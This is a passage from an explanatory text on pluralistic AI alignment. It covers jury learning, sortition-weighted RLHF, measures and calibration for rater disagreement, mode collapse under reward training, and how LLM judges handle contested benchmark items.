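No division of jury seats by age makes B the more likely verdict, even though 40% of the pool prefers it. A designer who wants to give that 40% more influence has to use a trait that correlates more strongly with the preference, or pick jurors by their past labels.

### Predicting toxicity ratings

To predict a juror's vote, Gordon and colleagues adapted a recommender system, the kind of program that predicts how someone will rate a film. Their network combines three lists of numbers, which represent the text, the groups the rater belongs to, and the individual rater. The numbers for the text come from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. The group numbers help when a rater has labelled few examples. The individual numbers capture how that person differs from others in the same groups.

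The training data contained 107,620 social media comments with five labels each, from 17,280 raters. Everyone had rated at least 20 comments and reported traits such as gender, race, age and politics. The researchers tested the model on 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training:

| What the model knows about the rater | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one pooled prediction for everyone) | 0.90 |
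| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and identity | 0.61 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from giving the model the rater's identity. The errors also became more even across racial groups. The pooled model was off by 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, while the full model was off by 0.62 and 0.65.

Errors in predicting individual raters partly cancel out when a jury's ratings are averaged. Gordon and colleagues found 550 cases in which ten people had rated the same comment, and treated each group of ten as a jury. The full model's prediction of the jury's mean rating was off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model.

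They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, all under 35, to read sample comments and then compose juries for a fictional platform. Sixteen of the juries were usable. In the original dataset, 74% of the raters behind a typical comment were White, or about nine seats in twelve. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, roughly reversing the proportions. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted.

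For jurors who fit these specifications, the jury model's average error was 0.62 and the pooled model's was 1.05. The pooled model did worse here than in the general test, probably because the moderators had favored people unlike most of the raters in its training data.

On average, the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of the pooled model's classifications. Raters were more divided on the comments whose classification changed. Two random raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

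However, the 13.6% includes differences between the two models being compared as well as the effect of the seats. The models would sometimes disagree even if the jury had the same mix of people as the dataset. A better test would run the jury model once with the dataset's mix and once with the moderators' seats, then count how many outcomes change.

### Juries that choose a chatbot's answer

Gordon and colleagues worked only with toxicity labels. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea to preference data. Each juror is a personal reward model that combines shared reward directions using personal weights, as in LoRe, except that the weights can be negative. A language model writes several candidate answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Because the jurors rank finished answers, the jury can be changed without retraining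 the language model.

With more than two candidates, the designer has to choose a voting rule as well as allocate the seats. The seven-to-five jury from the 60/40 pool picks A if only first choices count, but B under the Borda count. A would win under the Borda count only if the larger camp had at least nine of the twelve seats.

Freedman shows the same effect with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She specified their values by hand as weights on six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and drew 200 juries of 30 jurors for each setting. The table shows which answer won most often on a question about gender equality. Plurality counts only first choices, while instant runoff eliminates the weakest answers one by one and transfers their votes.

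| Jury | Plurality or instant runoff | Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | Answer 6 | Answer 6 |
| 20th century | Answer 8 | Answer 8 |
| 21st century | Answer 3 | Answer 3 |
| Equal seats for all three | Answer 6 | Answer 8 |

The mixed jury picked the 16th century's favorite under two rules and the 20th century's under the other two. Its results depended heavily on which jurors were drawn, and the leading answer won only 55% to 67% of the time. Across three questions, juries from a single century picked the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed juries did so in one of three. The experiment is small and its jurors are invented, so it shows how the method works but not how often real juries would split this way.

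Freedman's main aim is to let a model follow changing values. The developer keeps the reward directions, estimates weights for new participants, and retires the oldest jurors. If the population's values shift by at most $\delta$ per round of recruitment and the jury contains people from the last $\omega$ rounds, out-of-date jurors add at most

$$\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. For five rounds this is $2\delta$. A shorter window makes the jury more current but smaller, so chance affects it more. The bound also leaves out any new concern that the old directions can't express. If people start to care about something that played no part in the original data, recruiting new jurors won't help.

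*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses panels in training. It draws them at random from PRISM's raters, subject to demographic quotas, and calculates each rater's chance of selection. If a group makes up 40% of the target population but only 10% of the raters, each of its members has to serve about six times as often as a rater outside it to fill the quota. Weighting labels this way corrects the group's share but gives a few people a great deal of influence.

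### Who allots the seats

Whoever allots the seats may be able to decide the outcome. In the A–B example, moving two seats is enough to change the result, and the search for a counterfactual jury automatically finds which seats to move. A company that wants B could adjust the seats until the jury chooses B, then present the result as the jury's decision. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that designers could exclude a relevant group, and that platforms could use a jury to evade blame. A hand-picked jury also lacks the random or representative selection that Coyne considers necessary for raters to have authority.

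Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting also allots seats, but implicitly. In a vote among the toxicity raters, White people hold about nine seats in twelve simply because of who labeled the comments, and no one has to defend that choice. Filtering raters for quality also changes who holds the seats, which is why some majority verdicts flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters they considered inconsistent.

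Muhumuza and colleagues trained a hate speech model with separate outputs for 106 raters, then averaged them all. They point out that averaging can remove minority views from the final prediction even if the model has learned them. They couldn't try jury learning instead because their dataset has no information about raters' demographics.

The reply shows that the default isn't neutral, but not that a deliberate choice is better. A panel assembled by accident may be unrepresentative, but nobody adjusted it to get a particular verdict. Choosing the seats explicitly is an improvement if other people can inspect and contest the choice. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone try out alternatives. A developer could go further by fixing the seats before seeing any verdicts, or by drawing jurors at random.

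The public may still not accept a jury's decisions. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than either algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The juries were described as real users who would deliberate, so a panel of predicted users might well seem less legitimate.

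### Jurors who never deliberate

Predicted jurors can't hear evidence or change each other's minds. If eight of twelve are predicted to say that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president, the jury gives that outdated answer. In a real jury room, one of the other four might look it up. Discussion can matter for harder questions too. The researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed much more often after talking.

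Gordon and colleagues say they borrow only two features of real juries, group voting and the selection of jurors. Leaving out deliberation has some advantages, since discussion can push a group towards extremes. First reactions may be what a designer needs to know whether a comment would hurt the people it targets. They are a weaker basis for deciding whether a chatbot should discuss elections, because people might change their minds after hearing the arguments.

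### Groups with few raters

Designers may most want to hear from groups that have few raters. The system does not seat a group if the dataset has too few of its members to fill the seats, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators requested.

Describing missing raters to the model is a poor substitute for having their ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat for raters in the training data. Adding a rater ID improved them much more, and using both was no better than the ID alone. Neither helped for new raters. The traits had mostly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique, because the combination then worked like an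 ID.

Gordon and colleagues tested their model without rater IDs but not without group traits, so their results don't show that group traits add anything once the model has the rater's ID. Filling a jury seat for a group therefore requires actual members of that group who have labeled enough items.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, retested the jury architecture on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity data. Xu and colleagues suggest that results vary across datasets because raters disagree for different reasons in each, and that individual preferences may matter more than group differences in some datasets.

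### One verdict for everyone

A jury also still issues one verdict, and users don't see how the jurors split, though the designer can. If seven of twelve seats always go to people who like long answers, everyone gets long answers, whatever the other five jurors prefer.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead preserves the split between raters. It trains several reward models and weights them so that, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. Two models are enough for the 60/40 pool. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. Training requires the share of raters who prefer each answer, but not rater IDs or groups. The developer then fine-tunes a separate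 language model on each reward model and can show users an answer from each, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

This method represents whoever labelled the data, so the developer still has to decide who that should be. It also doesn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, since a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up.

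## Testing whether disagreement survived

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly. If the model makes the same prediction for every rater, disagreement limits its accuracy. In the 60/40 pool, the best such model ranks the answers A, B, C. It matches 60% of individual labels on A against B, 60% on A against C and 100% on B against C, or 73.3% on average. Neither a bigger model nor cleaner data could raise that figure, though a developer who saw it might try either.

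Scoring against majority labels removes the limit, but it also removes the minority from the test:

| What the model predicts | Individual labels | Majority labels | Labels from the 60% | Labels from the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C for everyone | 73.3% | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| B, A, C for everyone | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Each rater's own ranking | 100% | not applicable | 100% | 100% |

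The second row is the Borda ranking. It scores much worse than the first on majority labels but is twice as accurate for the people on whom the first does worst.

With real data, the developer has to estimate the ceiling from a few raters per pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. On average, 74.1% of a pair's raters were in the majority, and the paper treats this as the accuracy of a typical rater. The paper also gives a second ceiling of 76.7%, for a model that is right on every clear pair and guesses on the narrowly split ones. An accuracy above 78%, according to the paper, probably means that test data leaked into training or that the labels are faulty.

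In a small panel, the majority's share overestimates how accurately a new rater's choice can be predicted. Five people can't split more evenly than three to two. When five raters are drawn from a pool that splits 60/40 between A and B, the majority holds 70% of them on average, but nobody can predict a sixth rater's choice correctly more than 60% of the time. Predicting each rater's choice from the majority of the other four gives too low a figure, 53%, because four people often fail to show which response the pool prefers. A developer can report both figures as a range.

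### Measures that can see a split

A better test compares the predicted shares of raters with the actual ones. If a model predicts that a share $p_k$ of raters will choose label $k$, and a share $q_k$ does, three common measures are

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of raters that the prediction puts under the wrong label. The Brier score squares the errors, so one large error costs more than several small ones. The log score penalizes confident mistakes most heavily and becomes infinite if the model rules out a label that somebody chose. For A against B in the 60/40 pool, the scores are:

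| Predicted share for A | Accuracy on individual labels | TV | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.304 | 1.85 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows, but every other measure is best in the last row. The best possible log score here is 0.67 instead of zero. It depends on how divided people are, so log scores can only be compared on the same items.

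These measures don't show whether the model has learned which raters prefer which responses. A prediction of 60% is equally accurate for the 60/40 pool and for a pool in which each rater picks the same response 60% of the time. To check whether an annotator-conditioned model has learned individual preferences, the developer needs its accuracy for each rater on pairs left out of training. Averaging these accuracies over raters instead of labels keeps those who labeled the most pairs from dominating the result.

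The developer should also report accuracy for the worst-served group, but the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be below that group's true accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for each of ten groups, and the test has 50 labels per group. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 60% on average. The developer can avoid this bias by finding the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

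### The floor set by a few labels

The actual shares are uncertain too. With $n$ raters per item, the shares in the sample differ by chance from those in the pool, so even a model that predicts the pool perfectly has an average Brier score of

$$\frac{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}{n}$$

With five raters, this floor is 0.48/5 = 0.096 for A against B. It adds to the model's own error, so the model that predicts 80% would score 0.176 on average instead of 0.080. The floor is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their expected order, but a developer who expects a perfect model to score zero will overestimate how much a model can still improve. With 25 raters, the floor falls to 0.019.

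The developer doesn't know $q_k$ and has to use the sampled shares in the formula. Small samples look more unanimous than the pool they come from, so the estimate averages only $(n-1)/n$ of the true value. With five raters, that average is 0.077 instead of 0.096.

### Calibrating a model trained on majority labels

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* to find out how much a model loses by training on majority labels. They studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most raters considered cyberbullying. Five crowdworkers had graded each comment, and all five chose the same severity (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of them.

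The researchers trained 11 versions of a small language model, and the best five scored almost the same against the majority label, with a macro-F1 between 0.68 and 0.70. They then calibrated a version trained on majority labels, which means they adjusted its predicted probabilities without retraining it.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no calibration | 0.294 |
| Calibrated with one number, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
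| Calibrated with 12 numbers, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| Calibrated with 12 numbers, fitted to the raters' shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on the raters' shares, then calibrated in the same way | 0.137 |
| Estimated floor | 0.069 |

The one-number method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output scores by a constant. A constant of 2 turns a prediction of 90% against 10% into 75% against 25%. It never changes which label the model considers most likely, but it corrects overconfidence, and this alone closed half the gap between the first row and the floor. The 12-number version can also learn that comments the model grades as mild often get some votes for moderate. With the raters' shares, it closed 67% of the gap. (The floor is an underestimate for the reason above. Correcting it to about 0.086 would raise this to 72%.)

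Training on the shares closed another 3% of the gap. The improvement of 0.007 is small, but its 95% interval (0.005 to 0.010) excludes zero, and a similar gain appeared in all five repetitions with different random seeds. The gain seems to come from how raters actually divided, because when Bisharat and colleagues instead softened every majority label by a fixed amount, the calibrated model scored 0.143, almost the same as with ordinary majority labels. Calibration was still necessary, since the model trained on the shares scored 0.155 without it, worse than the calibrated majority model. Training on the shares also gave no clear advantage on severe comments, which matter most to a moderator.

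A small change in the average score can still affect many items. The two calibrated models assigned the highest probability to different grades for 19% of comments, but they differed on whether a comment was severe in only 2% of cases.

Fitting the 12 calibration numbers to one label per comment worked as well as fitting them to all five, because the method depends only on how people divide across the whole dataset. A developer with one rater per item can therefore calibrate a model, but still needs several raters per item to check the result.

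A lookup table that gives every comment the average split for its predicted grade scored 0.154, so most of the recovered "distribution" reflects how raters usually split rather than which comments they disagree on. The distribution-trained model's uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and calibration didn't help. The models fit worst on unanimous comments, where they spread probability across grades even though the raters had all chosen the same one.

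A reward model would have the same problem. If it predicts an 80% chance that raters prefer A to B, dividing its score differences by 3.4 corrects this to 60%. But the same division would also lower a correct 99% prediction for B over C to 79%.

The result held only partly on two other datasets. On EPIC, where people judge whether a text is ironic, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, and training on the raters' shares brought this to 67%. On ConvAbuse, which covers abuse of chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%. Temperature scaling again accounted for most of the improvement, but most of the gap on ConvAbuse remained.

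EPIC also records gender. Men and women called about the same share of texts ironic, but their majorities differed on 26% of items. Some of this may be chance, since one vote can change a small group's majority. The calibrated majority model had a Brier score of 0.212 against men's labels and 0.249 against women's. Training on the shares improved these to 0.205 and 0.244, so the difference between the groups stayed about the same. A model that gives one distribution per text can't match both groups when they read the text differently. One group may also have a higher floor, which would account for part of the difference, so Bisharat and colleagues recommend comparing each group's score with its own floor.

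### From labels to a trained language model

Even if a reward model passes all these tests, the language model trained on the labels may not behave differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* tested whether the language model's behavior changes. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender. The 1,761 prompt–response pairs had an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters judged toxicity on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

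The researchers combined the ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version of the data. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most were "uncensored" versions without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, a 53% larger reduction.

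That difference is large for this experiment. Collapsing the five-point scale to a binary one worsened the result by 0.044, and models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Women had tended to rate the responses as more toxic, so at least some of the disagreement between the groups carried over to the trained models when the researchers kept the two groups' ratings separate.

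The comparison with majority voting shows that a vote is a poor way to combine a few graded ratings, but it doesn't show how a vote between two answers would perform. With about three raters and five levels, there is often no single most common rating. Two raters who disagree always tie, as do three who all choose different levels, and the researchers broke ties at random. Their majority vote was often one person's rating, which may be why it did little better than picking a rating at random. An average can use all three ratings even when no two match.

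The versions also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while averaging or voting left 1,761, one per item. Size can't explain most of the advantage that keeping every rating had over voting, because averaging did nearly as well with the same number of ratings as voting. Full consensus is harder to judge because raters disagreed on about 85% of items, so it would have left only about 260 items.

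GPT-4o-mini scored all the results, but two human experts checked only 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it means readers can't tell from them whether a model has learned a range of views.

### Why a faithful reward model can still produce one answer

Suppose a reward model represents the split between A and B exactly, with A's score ahead by 0.41. If a language model writes A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is

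$$a\,r(A) + (1-a)\,r(B)$$

This grows with $a$ whenever A leads at all, so the best strategy is to write A every time. A distributional reward model has the same result if the developer ranks answers by their mean or by a low percentile, because one answer still comes first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective itself causes mode collapse, a narrowing of outputs. Flawed rewards and poor tuning contribute, but they don't fully explain why it persists under careful tuning.

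The penalty for drifting from the frozen copy reduces the effect but doesn't reliably preserve the split. If the penalty is weak, a 60% preference can still turn into an answer that the model gives 98% of the time. A penalty weight of 1 reproduces the split only if the frozen copy starts out balanced. If the copy writes A 90% of the time, the trained model writes A 93% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the same weight controls how far the model may drift and how strongly it favors the majority, so the developer can't choose the two separately.

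*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can produce less variety than the target (collapse) or more, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either error. A test should therefore compare the outputs with a specified target, not only reward variety.

Several recent methods make the target part of training. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to match specified proportions of different kinds of output while also rewarding success at the task. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a penalty for the gap between how often the model produces each output and the frequency implied by its reward. That paper studies varied solutions to reasoning problems, so it doesn't show that the method would preserve differences in people's preferences.

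Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model directly on the share of people who gave each answer. On survey questions about politics, religion and similar topics, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 for questions left out of training. Adjusting a single temperature instead lowered it only to 0.17. Training helped less on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, where the total variation distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67.

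Training on the game-show answers also made the model tell jokes without their punchlines and cut off about one short story in three. It raised the model's score on a general-knowledge test, whereas training on the survey questions lowered it. Jo concludes that such side effects are hard to predict, so a developer who trains a model to match proportions should also test unrelated abilities.

To check the proportions, the developer has to sample many answers to the same prompt, sort them by type and compare the shares with the target. With 100 samples, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points.

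Matching the shares suits a model that simulates a survey, but it doesn't necessarily please more users. If a chatbot randomly writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, members of the 60/40 pool get their favorite answer 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always writes A, they get their favorite 60% of the time on average. Variety helps individual users more if they can choose between the answers or the model has some information about what they want.

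### Contested items in benchmarks

A benchmark can penalize a model for handling disagreement well. Many benchmarks use another language model as a judge, and developers often validate the judge against people's pooled labels, which can make it look better than it is. In the 60/40 pool, a judge that always prefers A to B matches the majority label every time, while two raters match each other only 52% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooled labels often made AI judges appear to equal or surpass people. In a comparison that treated humans and judges the same way, humans did better overall on all three of the study's benchmarks.

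Zhang and colleagues examined what a judge does when raters disagree. They gave it pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often it named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater preferred the losing answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

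On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. It was somewhat less decisive on HelpSteer2, except where raters felt strongly. Naming a winner can be reasonable, since three of four raters may have preferred that answer, but it does more damage when the judge consistently favors one side. When one answer complied with a request, the other refused and raters disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. WildBench's judge preferred compliance on all 21 prompts where Zhang and colleagues had found this kind of choice. A company that deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points for following it.

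Such a bias can decide a ranking. Suppose two models are equally good on pairs where raters agree, and the judge prefers the first model's style on 70% of contested pairs. If 39% of the benchmark is contested, as in MultiPref, the first model wins 58% of all comparisons and looks clearly better.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks of general ability use only items on which people agree. This makes sense for a test that names one winner per item, but the developer needs several human labels per item to find the contested ones, because models are still poor at identifying them. If the developer deleted the contested items, there would be nothing left to test how a model handles disagreement. The developer can keep them as a separate test and score the model against the share of raters who preferred each response, or against each rater's own choice.
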